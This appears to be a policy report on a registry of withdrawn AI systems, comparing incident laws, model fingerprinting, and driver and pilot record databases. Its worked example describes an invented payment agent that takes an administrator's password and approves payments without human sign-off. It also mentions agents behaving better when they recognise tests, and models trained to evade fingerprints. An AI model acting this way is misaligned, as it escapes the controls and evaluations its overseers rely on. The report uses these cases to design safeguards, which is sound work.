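| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from the same dates) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority | Nothing | No |
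| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office, national authorities where appropriate | Nothing | No |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No access to individual reports | No |

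Suppose a developer is about to release a model that works by itself for hours. In the final internal tests, the model repeatedly goes beyond what its user has allowed, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, and the developer shelves it. The tests ran in a sealed environment, and the model harmed nobody outside the company.

None of the European duties applies. The developer never supplied the model to anyone, which rules out Articles 20 and 73, and the tests caused no serious incident to report to the AI Office. The developer would send California an incident report only if the model had also deceived it in a way that indicated catastrophic risk. It might mention the model in a quarterly summary to the state if staff had been using the model and the firm had assessed the catastrophic risk. New York's law would probably treat the incident report the same way.

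If SAFE existed, it might treat the tests as a near miss, but only if the model had tried something like a break-in. Exceeding a user's instructions on a spreadsheet would not be enough. The October list of members does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

That leaves the two voluntary channels. A member of the Forum could report the failure to the other five under the heading of model autonomy, and they could use the information to improve their tests. The member would not have to report it, or to mention that it had shelved the model. If the developer were OpenAI and an employee flagged the behaviour, the company might publish an account within a few weeks, which every rival could read. If the developer were any other firm, a competitor outside the Forum, such as Mistral or xAI, would learn of the failure only if the firm announced it.

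## What a registry entry contains and how it identifies a system

A firm can screen an AI system only if it can match the system to the right entry, and AI systems have no identifier as stable as those of drugs or cars. Matching a withdrawn drug is fairly easy because the molecule stays the same whatever name is on the box. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked up withdrawn medicines by chemical name and needed the trade or code name only when that search failed. Cars are easier still, since each one keeps the same identification number for life.

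Developers can release one set of weights under several names, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Others can download weights, such as Gemma's, and build them into products under new names. One name can also cover several versions, as "GPT-4o" did. A developer could also train a shelved model further and release it under a new name, as might happen with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Sometimes the fault lies in how a model is set up rather than in its weights. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe an agent as a model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory and scaffolding (the software that steers the model through a task). The agent acts through tools, and each user's instance has its own tools, memory and history. Two banks could therefore run the same weights and get different behaviour because only one gave its agent a password. An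 entry that names only the model will alarm both banks, but if it names only the setup with the password, the other bank may never check whether its own agent would misuse one too.

Regulators of medical AI already have this problem. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 medical device databases from around the world as they stood in May 2025. Product and manufacturer names could differ between jurisdictions, and most databases had no tag for devices that use AI. The UK's public register did not disclose device names. Approvals, adverse events and recalls were typically recorded in separate databases, and frequent updates could make a product differ from the version its maker had tested. Makers of these products must deal with an authority before they can sell them, so a voluntary registry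 would probably do worse unless it set its identification rules at the start.

### Names, version numbers and hashes

An entry needs the product's name because every buyer knows it, but a name is too broad to screen with. A version number is much better, though developers assign these numbers themselves and can change a system's standing instructions or filters without changing the number.

The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of unique identifiers for medical devices, with product names, models and versions. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a precedent for national registers of frontier models. It proposes that developers could group models into families, keep full information only on the most capable model in each respect, and check their entries twice a year. This would reduce paperwork for a government that wants an overview,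 but it suits withdrawals badly because the faulty model may be a smaller member of the family, and a faulty version can be released and withdrawn between two checks, as the GPT-4o update was.

Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each agent instance that links to information about that instance, including certificates that the issuer can revoke. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a permanent identifier, which is never deleted or reassigned even if the agent's name, certificates or status change. It is a single-author draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, due to expire in October 2026. The draft ties the strongest identities to security chips, but a chip identifies the machine that an agent runs on, which is of little use if the fault is in weights running on thousands of machines. A registry could still usefully copy the separation between a permanent identifier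 and changeable details, by giving each withdrawn version a permanent number and attaching names, status and later corrections to it.

A cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, is far more exact. Identical files always give the same string, and changing a single bit gives a different one. If the reporting firm put the hash of the withdrawn weights in its entry, anyone with a downloaded copy could quickly check whether it was the same file, and the firm would not have to reveal the weights.

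A hash matches only exact copies of a file, so it fails to identify a model after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, often by tiny amounts, and the new file has an unrelated hash even if the model behaves almost as before and keeps its dangerous flaw. Some developers store their adjustments in a separate small file called an adapter, in which case the original file still matches until someone merges the two. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, also changes the hash. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can even reorder the units inside the network, which changes the file but not the model's outputs.

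A matching hash is close to proof that a buyer has the withdrawn file, but a mismatch proves very little. Customers who use a model on the developer's servers can't compute a hash because they never receive the file.

### How well fingerprints survive modification

A fingerprint is a measurement that should stay similar when someone modifies a model and differ between models trained separately. Researchers mostly work on fingerprints to catch people who copy weights without permission. Registry operators face the same technical question of whether one model derives from another.

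Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested six methods on 56 models from seven families. Each family contained a base model and modified versions of it, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized ones. Each method gave every pair of models a similarity score of up to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a match. They also checked whether each method still recognised an older model, Llama-2-7b, after heavy retraining and after pruning, which removes parts of the network to make it smaller.

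| Method | What it compares | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs rejected | Score after retraining on 500 billion tokens | Lowest score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights directly | 91.7% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 100% | 0% | 0.995 | 0.42 |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% | 0.996 | 0.69 |
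| AttnDiff | Attention patterns on paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TrFP | Changes in internal activity from layer to layer | 100% | 100% | 0.999 | 0.88 |

Methods that compare weights never matched unrelated models, and light fine-tuning hardly affected their results. After training on 5 million further tokens (words or pieces of words), Llama-2-7b still scored above 0.99 on both of these methods, but they failed to identify it after very heavy retraining or pruning. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff identified most modified models, but also matched most unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data for similar purposes represent things in similar ways. A registry that relied on any of these three methods would link unrelated products to withdrawn ones.

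The cut-off of 0.5 explains some of these false matches. AttnDiff gave related pairs an average score of 0.988 and unrelated pairs 0.751, so a stricter cut-off would presumably reject many more of the unrelated pairs. The method's own paper, *AttnDiff* (2026), reported scores of at least 0.9879 after pruning, which is less impressive when unrelated models can score 0.75. REEF has a worse problem, because its scores for related and unrelated models overlap. Even after a statistical correction, it rated one Qwen base model as closer to an unrelated model than to its own instruction-tuned version.

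TrFP, the method Tang and colleagues developed, made no mistakes on the 770 pairs. Its confidence was somewhat lower for quantized models, with an average score of 0.88, and for merged ones, at 0.81. Its fingerprints take less than 0.3 megabytes, so the host would not need to store anyone's weights. The researchers also attacked their own method by training models to evade it. The score fell towards −1 when the attacker knew the test prompts, but stayed above 0.5 on prompts the attacker had not seen. The host would therefore have to keep its prompts secret.

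These results come from tests by TrFP's own developers on models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. TrFP also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a bank can't use it on a model it rents through an API, the interface through which the bank's software sends requests to the model developer's servers.

Fingerprinting a model through an API works much less well than fingerprinting it with access to its internals. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded prompts and measured how the answers changed, using at most 200 queries per model on a benchmark of 149 models. Given one derived model and one unrelated model, their method would rank the derived one as more similar to the original 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With false alarms limited to 1% of unrelated models, it caught about 37%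 of derived ones. REEF, which they ran with access to the models' internals, caught 63%. They suggest this gap exists because weights are almost unique to each model, but much of the information about them is lost on the way to the output.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many false matches when a registry screens many products. If a registry checks 1,000 products through their APIs and 20 of them derive from a withdrawn model, at these rates it would find about seven of the 20 and wrongly flag about ten of the other 980. Most of its flags would be wrong, so the results are good enough for deciding which suppliers to question, but not for publishing a match.

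A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, or by altering its weights directly. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most fingerprinted models kept the fingerprint after fine-tuning on two public datasets, and it also survived quantization. This method looks promising for hosted models if the fingerprint shows up in their answers. However, the developer has to add it before anyone knows that the model is unsafe, so the registry would need members to fingerprint every model they release.

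The easiest alternative is declared lineage, where each developer states which model it started from. No amount of fine-tuning invalidates the statement, but its accuracy depends on the developer knowing the answer and reporting it honestly. Others can check the statement if the weights are available. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) describes MoTHer, a technique that uses the weights to reconstruct which models were fine-tuned from which others.

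A match with a withdrawn system is a good reason to test a product for the hazard in the registry entry. Lineage alone doesn't show whether a product is dangerous, because later training may have removed the flaw, and an unrelated model may have acquired the same flaw from the same kind of training. The most practical arrangement is probably to require a name, version and declared parent in every entry, add a hash of the weights where people can download them, and use fingerprints to investigate suspicious cases.

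### The fields of an entry

Public databases of AI incidents are a poor template for registry entries. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another open catalogue, using data from May 2024. They shared only six fields: an ID, a headline, a description, a date, the deployer and the developer. The AI Incident Database had no separate field for the system's name, so a buyer could look up a developer's history but could not reliably look up a product. The severity of an incident was also hard to judge from either database.

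A minimal entry for a withdrawal needs nine fields. To see how they work, suppose an invented company called Corvane sells an agent, Tally, that prepares payments for small businesses. Tally may draft payments, but a person has to approve them. In March 2027, two pilot customers notice payments that nobody approved. Corvane discovers that when approval was slow, Tally found an administrator's password in a shared folder and approved the payments itself.

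| Field | Entry for Tally | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| System | Tally 3.2; hash of its weights; instructions, version 14; tools: email, shared folders, payment software | Screening |
| Parent model | Corvane Base 7, fine-tuned; Corvane's help-desk chatbot uses the same parent | Screening |
| Release status | Pilot with 40 customers since January 2027; weights never published | Screening |
| Hazard | Exceeded its permissions by using a password that nobody had given it | Both |
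| Evidence | Customer reports on 2 and 4 March; same behaviour in 18 of 600 test runs, but in none of 600 with the previous model and identical tools | Learning |
| Confidence | High that the new model is responsible; low that a training reward for finishing tasks is the reason | Learning |
| Scope of withdrawal | All 40 customers in all countries from 5 March 2027; the chatbot remains on sale | Screening |
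| Remedy | Payment software now rejects approvals from the agent; retraining under way | Both |
| Conditions for return | No attempts to exceed permissions in 3,000 test runs, confirmed by an outside laboratory | Both |

The system field has to cover the tools and instructions as well as the model. The draft of SAFE already asks members to preserve much of this evidence after an incident. With this record, the firm can swap one component at a time to find the fault. Corvane put the previous model into the same setup and the behaviour disappeared, so the new model is the likely cause. If the previous model had used the password too, Corvane should have suspected the tools or the instructions, and its entry should not have cast doubt on other products built on Base 7.

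Customers of the help-desk chatbot have reason to ask questions because, although the chatbot can't make payments, Corvane doesn't yet know whether the tendency came from the parent model or from Tally's fine-tuning. They would find the entry through its parent field.

Evidence and confidence are separate fields because a firm can be sure that something happened without knowing why. Corvane's theory about the training reward is the most useful part of the entry for a rival that trains agents, but also the most likely to be wrong. Corvane can share it early by marking it as a low-confidence guess.

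The conditions for return should be specific enough for someone else to check. If an agent makes no attempts in *n* independent test runs, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Corvane's 3,000 clean runs would put the rate below about 0.1%, compared with the 3% it measured in March. But this bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better in it.

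Screening works best if firms complete the fields used for it in a fixed format, with dates and standard categories, so that a buyer's software can search them. The fields used for learning need room for explanation. A developer that only wanted to learn from an entry could do without the system and parent fields if the hazard and evidence were described in enough detail.

### Lists of withdrawn medicines

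International records of withdrawn medicines have existed for decades. In 1982 the UN General Assembly asked for a list of products that governments had banned, withdrawn, severely restricted or not approved because they harmed health or the environment. The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies the information on medicines and also reports safety decisions in a newsletter. The list is broader than a registry of withdrawals because it includes restrictions. It also records decisions made by governments, whereas an AI registry would record decisions made by firms.

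The list is also incomplete. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* took the years and places of withdrawal from two editions of the list, and used drug databases, regulators' websites and the medical literature for medicines missing from it. The study counted a country as having completely withdrawn a medicine only if the country had removed every preparation. An AI registry would need a similar rule for partial withdrawals like Gemma's.

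Onakpoya and colleagues searched even more widely, through the UN list, WHO bulletins, reference books, regulators' websites and medical journals. They found 644 withdrawn products and excluded 182, including 75 withdrawn for commercial reasons. Most of the other exclusions were herbal or over-the-counter products. They counted a withdrawal as commercial only if documents from a regulator showed that the company had acted solely for that reason. That left 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. For each one they recorded the launch, the first report of the reaction, the first withdrawal and the countries involved, and graded the best evidence from before the withdrawal on a five-level scale. One researcher extracted the data and another checked it.

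For 330 of the withdrawn drugs, or 71%, the best evidence was case reports, which describe what happened to individual patients. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported 33 withdrawals, about 7%. The evidence seems to have improved over time. Among withdrawn drugs, case reports were the basis for 85% of withdrawals of those launched in the 1950s, 64% for the 1990s and 35% for 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 products.

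An AI registry should accept entries based on weak evidence, as long as they are labelled as such. Developers may often be able to gather stronger evidence than doctors can. Corvane can run Tally 600 times in a sealed environment within days to see how often it fails, whereas it would be unethical to give a patient a suspect drug 600 times to see how often the liver fails.

The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Over the decades, problems were reported sooner after launch, but among drugs launched after 1960 the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Onakpoya and colleagues note, however, that from 1985 over 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole set. Part of any improvement comes from how the study selected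 drugs, since a drug launched in 2000 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about 13 years.

An entry should give the date of the first warning as well as the date of withdrawal. Without both dates, nobody could tell whether firms were slow to find hazards or slow to act on them. Tally's entry shows three days between the first complaint and the withdrawal.

Of the 462 medicines, 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide and 179 (39%) in only one country. Countries in Africa withdrew significantly fewer products than countries on other continents. Onakpoya and colleagues link this to weaker regulators and less monitoring, and conclude that harmful drugs probably stay on sale there for longer.

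The 39% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers did not know where each drug had been approved. Some of the 179 drugs may have been sold in only one country, so that withdrawal there removed them from the market entirely. An AI registry can avoid this gap by recording where and through which channels a system was available, as well as where the firm withdrew it. Geography may matter less for hosted models, since Anthropic could disable Fable 5 worldwide at once, but downloaded weights could stay in use for years, much like a drug that only some countries have banned.

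### Two European databases

Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous consumer products, resembles a registry of withdrawals more closely than the lists of medicines do. It covers goods such as toys, cosmetics and electrical appliances, but not food, medicines or medical devices. When a national authority finds a dangerous product, it sends an alert to the other countries so they can check their own markets. The public version of an alert typically includes a photograph, the brand, the model or batch number, the risk and the measure taken, such as a recall.

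A parent can use a Safety Gate alert to check a toy at home, because the batch number is printed on the toy and the toy has not changed since it was made. The maker of a hosted AI system can alter any label on it, and the system may have changed by the time a customer reads the alert. Safety Gate is also of limited use for learning from failures. An alert might record that a talking toy gave children dangerous advice, but it has no field for how the developer trained the model.

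The second database is specific to AI. According to the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, a proof-of-concept home page, providers must register high-risk systems and public administrations must register their use of them. Anyone can consult the database, but only supervisory authorities can see some security-related systems. Annex VIII of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to enter the system's trade name and any other unambiguous reference that makes it traceable. They must also enter whether the system is on the market or in service, is no longer on the market or in service, or has been recalled by the provider.

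The status field would make the EU database the first official EU-wide record of recalled AI systems, but that record will probably stay almost empty for some time. Registration applies to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and the high-risk rules for these do not start until December 2027. Even then, the database will leave out AI built into medical devices and other regulated products, general-purpose models offered on their own, and anything a developer shelved before release.

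Annex VIII also has no field for why a system was withdrawn or recalled. A bank could learn from the database that a provider had recalled its credit-scoring system, but not whether the system had discriminated against applicants or leaked their data.

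## How consent controls access to driver and pilot records

An entry explaining why a firm withdrew an AI system would help rivals and customers but could embarrass the firm that filed it, so a registry needs a rule on who can read what. One possible rule is a consent gate, which releases an entry only after a named party agrees. Competing employers in American trucking and aviation already share staff safety records this way. Trucking companies use the Drug and Alcohol Clearinghouse, a federal database of drivers who have failed or refused a drug or alcohol test or broken related rules. Airlines use the Pilot Records Database, which also covers training, discipline and dismissals.

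In both systems, access to a record requires the consent of the driver or pilot it describes. Those who refuse can't do the job, so even people with something to hide have a reason to agree.

### One driver's record

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States, opened the Clearinghouse to reports and queries on 6 January 2020. Before that, an employer had to ask a driver's former employers about violations, which worked only if the driver named them all. Since January 2023, employers have queried the Clearinghouse instead of asking former employers that FMCSA regulates.

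Suppose a driver called Reed works for one trucking company during the week and another at weekends. The weekday company sends her for a random drug test, and the laboratory finds cocaine. A medical review officer, a doctor who checks laboratory results, verifies the finding and must report it within two business days. The report must include Reed's name, date of birth and licence number, her employer, the reason for the test, its date and the drug. *Drug and Alcohol Clearinghouse* (2016) lists these requirements in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations.

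Employers report other violations themselves, within three business days. These include a test showing an alcohol concentration of 0.04 or higher, a refusal to take an alcohol test, and drinking on duty or drug use that the employer knows about. When an employer reports a driver for drinking on duty, there may be no laboratory result, so the employer has to describe the violation, name any witnesses, attach evidence for each fact and show that it gave the driver the same material.

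FMCSA notifies Reed by post or email that it has added the record. It sends another notice whenever it revises or removes the record or releases it to an employer, and a release notice must give the reason for the release. Reed can read her own record for free.

The weekday company must stop Reed from driving. The weekend company has no test result of its own, so it depends on the Clearinghouse to find out.

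### Limited and full queries

An employer must run a full query before letting a new driver do safety-sensitive work, such as operating a heavy truck. It must then check every driver at least once a year, but a limited query is enough for these checks. FMCSA's *Queries and Consent Requests* (2019), a one-page guide for employers, explains how the two queries differ.

| | Limited query | Full query |
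|---|---|---|
| What the employer learns | Whether the Clearinghouse holds any information about the driver | Details of violations and of the driver's progress towards returning to duty |
| Usual occasion | Annual check on a current driver | Check before hiring, or after a limited query finds a record |
| Consent | General, on paper or electronic, given outside the Clearinghouse; can cover several years | Specific and electronic, given inside the Clearinghouse for each query |
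| If the driver refuses | The employer can't run the query, and the driver can't do safety-sensitive work | The same |

Suppose the weekend company runs its annual limited query and learns that Reed has a record. She may not be barred from driving, because a limited query also picks up violations that a driver has resolved. The company has 24 hours to run a full query, and the regulations let Reed keep working during that time. If the company misses the deadline, it must take her off safety-sensitive work until a full query confirms that she isn't barred.

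The 24-hour rule prevents an employer from leaving an unexplained record in a file for months. It also covers drivers who don't respond to a consent request. The company can't complete the full query without Reed's electronic consent, so if she ignores the request, she still has to stop driving after a day.

Refusing outright would not help her either. FMCSA would tell the company that she had refused, and the company could not let her drive. A driver with a clean record who refused on principle would face the same ban. Refusal keeps the details private, but this is of real use only to someone who is leaving the work that the system covers.

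Drivers also have only partial control over when employers learn of changes to their records. Since March 2023, FMCSA has emailed employers when new information appears in a driver's record within 12 months of a pre-employment or annual query. The regulation provides for such notices for only 30 days after a query, and treats consent to the query as consent to the notice. FMCSA bases the longer period on a provision of federal privacy law for "routine use" of data. If the weekend company had queried Reed in March and she failed the test in June, the company would learn, without asking her again, that her record had changed, but it would still need her consent to see the new information.

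The regulations treat an application for a commercial licence as consent, so state licensing offices don't need a separate agreement from the driver. Since 18 November 2024, states have had to check the Clearinghouse before issuing, renewing or upgrading a commercial licence. If a check shows that a driver is barred, the state must stop the upgrade and begin to downgrade the licence. Previously, an employer that skipped its queries could have hired a barred driver whose licence still looked valid.

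### Returning to duty and clearing the record

To drive again, Reed first chooses a substance abuse professional, a clinician or counsellor with specified qualifications, and designates that person in the Clearinghouse. The professional assesses her, refers her for education or treatment, and reports when she has complied. Reed then needs a negative drug test, which her employer reports. The Clearinghouse then shows her as "not prohibited", and an employer can let her drive again.

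Follow-up tests continue under a plan that the professional sets, and if Reed changes jobs, the new employer takes over the plan. Since 9 November 2026, the summary of query results has shown employers which "not prohibited" drivers still have follow-up tests to complete, according to FMCSA's *2026 News and Email Archive* (2026).

Employers stop seeing the violation in their queries once Reed has completed every step, including the follow-up tests, and five years have passed. Finishing the tests in 18 months doesn't shorten the five years, and the violation stays visible indefinitely if a driver never starts the process.

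Reed can ask FMCSA to fix clerical mistakes in her record, such as a duplicate report, but she can't use this procedure to argue that the test was wrong. A driver can also have an employer's report of on-duty drinking removed if the employer failed to supply the required evidence. FMCSA has 45 days to decide on a complete petition, or 14 days if it agrees to hurry because the error is keeping the driver off the road. A driver who disagrees with the decision can ask for a review, which FMCSA must finish within 30 days.

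When FMCSA corrects or removes a record, it notifies every employer that saw the wrong version. This safeguard is valuable because correcting the database doesn't help a driver much if employers have already turned her down.

Employers may use what they learn only to decide whether a driver is barred, and may not share it with anyone who isn't involved in that decision. Employers, drivers and professionals who break the rules face civil or criminal penalties, and FMCSA can revoke the access of anyone who files false information or misuses a record.

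### False clearances and false violations

Requiring consent limits who can read a record but doesn't ensure that the record is accurate. *1 in 85*, a March 2026 investigation by the trucking news outlet FreightWaves, alleges that a truck driver with no clinical credentials registered as a substance abuse professional by ticking a box. He then allegedly charged barred drivers $100 to $350 to record steps they had never taken. By his own account he cleared more than 600 drivers, and unnamed sources told FreightWaves the number was closer to 1,000.

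These are allegations, and the figure of one in 85 cleared drivers looks too high. It appears to compare 1,000 false clearances with the 85,136 drivers who had passed a return-to-duty test but not finished their follow-up tests. Including the 40,950 who had finished them would make it one in 126, or about one in 210 if the man cleared only 600. Even that would be alarming for a single account. The consent requirement offered no protection because the drivers were paying for the false entries and had every reason to approve them.

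Fraudsters have also harmed innocent drivers. FreightWaves' *Clearinghouse fraud putting drugged drivers back on the road* describes official fraud alerts about people who enter false violations in a driver's record and demand money to remove them. FMCSA notifies the driver of each new entry, so the victim at least learns that something is wrong.

Land Line's *Feds tighten reins on identity verification for Drug and Alcohol Clearinghouse* (2026) reported that in April 2026 FMCSA announced identity checks for employers, medical review officers, substance abuse professionals and the outside administrators that employers hire. These checks should make it harder to use a false name. But proof of identity doesn't establish that someone holds a clinical licence, so on their own the checks would not stop an unqualified person from registering under a real name.

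### Two crashes and the Pilot Records Database

American airlines had to check pilots' backgrounds long before they had a shared database. The Pilot Records Improvement Act took effect in February 1997, after a series of accidents involving pilots with histories of poor training or judgement whose employers had not looked into their pasts. The Act required a hiring airline to obtain records from the pilot's current and previous employers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Driver Register, which helps trace a person's driving record. Airlines handled the requests by post, fax or email, and former employers sent whole files. The FAA's *Pilot Records Database* (2021), the rule that created the replacement for this system, describes how it fell short.

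On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the captain had responded wrongly to a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. He had failed practical tests in 1991 and 2002 and a proficiency check on the Saab 340 in October 2007, and had needed additional training three times as a first officer at Colgan.

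Colgan's account of that failure was inconsistent. The examiner said the captain had retrained and passed the next day, but the company's electronic records dated the second check 12 days after the first.

FAA guidance let hiring airlines decide whether to ask for records of a pilot's failed flight tests. The NTSB had already recommended in 2005 that airlines be required to obtain them, after a pilot who had failed numerous tests ditched an Air Sunshine aircraft near the Bahamas and two passengers died. After the Colgan crash, the NTSB repeated this advice and called for detailed training records that would pass to the next employer. In August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to build an electronic database.

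The Colgan crash is weaker evidence for a shared database than this history suggests. The NTSB did not list a lack of shared records among its four contributing factors, which included the crew's failure to monitor airspeed and the airline's procedures for icing conditions. Several of the captain's difficulties also occurred at Colgan, which could read its own files on them without another company's permission. Colgan might not have hired him if it had seen a shared record, but that record could not have made the airline act on the problems it already knew about.

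Congress later set a deadline of 30 April 2017 for the database, and the FAA missed it. On 23 February 2019 Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 cargo plane, crashed into Trinity Bay in Texas, killing the three people on board. Someone had accidentally activated the go-around mode, which crews use to abandon a landing and climb. The first officer became disoriented and pushed the nose down into a steep descent.

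This time the NTSB linked the crash directly to gaps in pilot records. According to the FAA, the NTSB found that the industry's methods of selecting and assessing pilots had contributed by failing to address the first officer's weak aptitude and poor response to stress, and that the FAA had contributed by failing to set up the database. The NTSB recommended that the database include all training a pilot starts as part of getting a job, even if the pilot never finishes it or never works for that operator. It also wanted a search by pilot certificate number to bring up records from every previous employer.

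The recommendation on unfinished training addresses a weakness, because a pilot who drops out of a course may have no completed check to report. The FAA replied that it could require reports only from operators that had employed the pilot. Its rule covers training that a new employee does before starting to fly, but a failure during a selection process could still go unrecorded if the pilot was never hired.

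### What employers report and pilots release

Under the rule's timetable, employers began reporting to the Pilot Records Database on 10 June 2022 and the old system ended on 9 September 2024. Employers must generally report the following within 30 days:

- drug and alcohol testing records
- training, qualification and proficiency records
- final disciplinary actions
- separation from employment, including dismissals
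- confirmation that they searched the pilot's motoring record

The FAA adds its own records of licences, failed practical tests, confirmed violations, accidents and incidents.

The duty to report separations matters because, without it, an employer could let a weak pilot resign quietly and pass the problem to the next company. Corporate flight departments, air tour operators and government bodies that fly aircraft may wait to report training records and some records of discipline and departures until a hiring operator asks for them. But they must promptly report any dismissal and any disciplinary action that removes a pilot from flying, even temporarily.

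An employer may not add records about a safety event that it reported through a voluntary safety programme. This keeps employers from screening people with information that was volunteered for learning, but it also makes the screening file less complete.

Pilots decide who can see their records. A pilot names an operator in writing and chooses how long its access lasts. Searching the driver register requires separate written consent. Operators can't browse the database for candidates or look up a rival's staff. But airlines and certain other operators must review the records before a new pilot starts flying for them, so a pilot who refuses consent can't start the job. The operator must also compare the database with the pilot's list of employers over the past five years, which makes it harder for the pilot to omit an employer.

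A failed drug test in the Clearinghouse automatically bars a driver, but the hiring operator decides how much weight to give a pilot's poor record. The NTSB thought that one failed flight test in an otherwise successful career should not count against an applicant, while several might be significant. The database holds only specified items from a pilot's file, so the operator may need to ask the former employer for more. Because the operator has this discretion, one desperate for crew could read a worrying record and still hire the pilot.

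Pilots can read their own records and must report any errors they find. The FAA marks a challenged record "in dispute" so that operators can see that the pilot disagrees with it. A former employer that accepts the error has 10 days to correct it. If it disagrees, it follows its own dispute procedure, which the rule requires to reach a result in a reasonable time, and the database then shows the outcome. The employer therefore judges a complaint against itself, whereas drivers in the Clearinghouse get a decision from the regulator, though on a much narrower range of mistakes.

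Records stay in the database until the FAA receives official notice of the pilot's death or 99 years have passed since the pilot's birth. Accuracy therefore matters even more than in the Clearinghouse, because a check that a pilot fails at 25 will still be visible to an employer 30 years later.

### Whether the systems have improved safety

According to FMCSA, employers had queried the Clearinghouse about more than 6.5 million different drivers by 1 October 2026, and employers and medical review officers report more than 50,000 violations to it each year. FMCSA's *December 2025 Monthly Summary Report* (2025) breaks down the status of every driver with a violation as of 2 January 2026.

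| Status | Drivers |
|---|---|
| At least one violation since January 2020 | 328,431 |
| Barred from driving | 202,345 |
| – had not started the return-to-duty process | 159,226 |
| – had started but were not yet eligible for a return-to-duty test | 19,401 |
| – were eligible for the test but had no negative result | 23,718 |
| No longer barred | 126,086 |
| – still had follow-up tests to complete | 85,136 |
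| – had completed the follow-up tests | 40,950 |

Almost four in five barred drivers had not begun the process that would let them return, and the share was about the same in October. Many may have left the industry and some could be driving illegally, but the figures don't distinguish between them. The 23,718 drivers who were eligible for a test had already completed their treatment or education. Some of them may be waiting for a company willing to hire them, because an employer has to report the negative result.

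CDLLife's *With CDL downgrade rule in full effect, number of 'Prohibited' CDL/CLP drivers* reported that 180,048 drivers were barred on 1 December 2024, so the number rose by about 12% in 13 months. This doesn't mean that drug use rose by 12%, because drivers who fail a test and leave trucking for good stay in the total. The total would therefore tend to grow even if fewer drivers failed each year.

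Positive drug findings fell by about 18%, from roughly 66,000 in 2022 to 53,900 in 2025, according to the figures for each substance in FMCSA's December report. The report gives a lower total for 2025, 50,176, which doesn't match its own breakdown. Findings may have fallen because the Clearinghouse deters drug use by making a failed test hard to hide from the next employer. But employers may also have tested fewer people, or users may have got better at avoiding detection. One test can produce several findings, so the count doesn't correspond exactly to the number of drivers.

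None of these numbers measures crashes. To show an effect on safety, a study would need to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the Clearinghouse. That is difficult because the rules took effect nationwide on the same day, which left no obvious comparison group, and the pandemic disrupted traffic a few months later. A study might get further by comparing companies that had often hired drivers with undisclosed violations to companies that rarely had.

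The effect of the Pilot Records Database is even harder to measure. In its 2021 rule, the FAA estimated a net cost of $67 million over ten years, at a 7% discount rate. It listed benefits such as faster retrieval and better-informed hiring, but did not quantify them. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that even a large improvement would be difficult to detect within a few years. The NTSB's finding on Atlas is an expert judgement about one accident. It is a serious reason to build the database, but it can't show how many accidents the database has since prevented.

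Both systems very probably make it harder to hide a bad record from a new employer, because they no longer depend on the applicant to disclose it. This plausibly prevents some crashes, but neither the activity counts nor the two accident investigations show how many.

### Why consent works in these systems

Consent works for drivers and pilots mainly because employers must check the records. If checking were optional, a company short of drivers might not bother, and a driver with a violation would look for such a company. Since every law-abiding employer checks, the driver has little to gain from trying other companies.

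Refusal also has to carry consequences as serious as those of a bad record. If Reed could refuse a query and keep driving, she and every other driver with an unresolved violation would have a strong reason to refuse. Employers would probably start to treat refusal as an admission, which would be unfair to people who simply valued their privacy. With the automatic ban, employers don't have to guess why a driver refused. But the ban puts heavy pressure on drivers, and an agreement that someone needs to keep a job is consent only in a loose sense.

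Because of this pressure, people must be able to see and dispute their records. If a driver can't realistically refuse consent, the notices, the limits on use and the right to a correction still give her some protection against a false entry. She can also read the record before she agrees to release it, so she at least knows what the employer will see.

Federal law makes both systems compulsory. A voluntary group of trucking companies could agree to check every applicant's records and turn away anyone who refused consent, but those applicants could apply to companies outside the group.

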